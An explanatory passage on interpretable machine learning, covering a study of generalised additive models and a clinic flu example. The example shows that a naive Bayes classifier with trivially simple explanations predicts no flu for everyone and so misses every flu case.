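In a 2025 study, Kruschel and others compared seven generalised additive models, which add up separate curves for the features, with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular data sets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though this gives no reason to expect the same with images or text. If every term in a generalised additive model involves only one feature, sorting finds a smallest sufficient reason, as it does for naive Bayes.

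An average over many data sets can hide a large loss on one of them. Suppose the clinic replaces the congestion network with a naive Bayes classifier, whose reasons are the easiest to compute, and fits it to unlimited data. The classifier treats season, allergy and congestion as independent given flu. Its probability of flu never exceeds 0.477, so it predicts "no flu" for everyone and is right 87.5% of the time. The original network is right 91.1% of the time and identifies 58% of the patients with flu.

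The naive Bayes classifier's decisions all have the same sufficient reason, the empty set, because the classifier always predicts no flu. That explanation is exact, short and quick to compute, but the classifier misses every case of flu. Before adopting a model for its explanations, the clinic should compare its mistakes with those of the best unrestricted model it can train.
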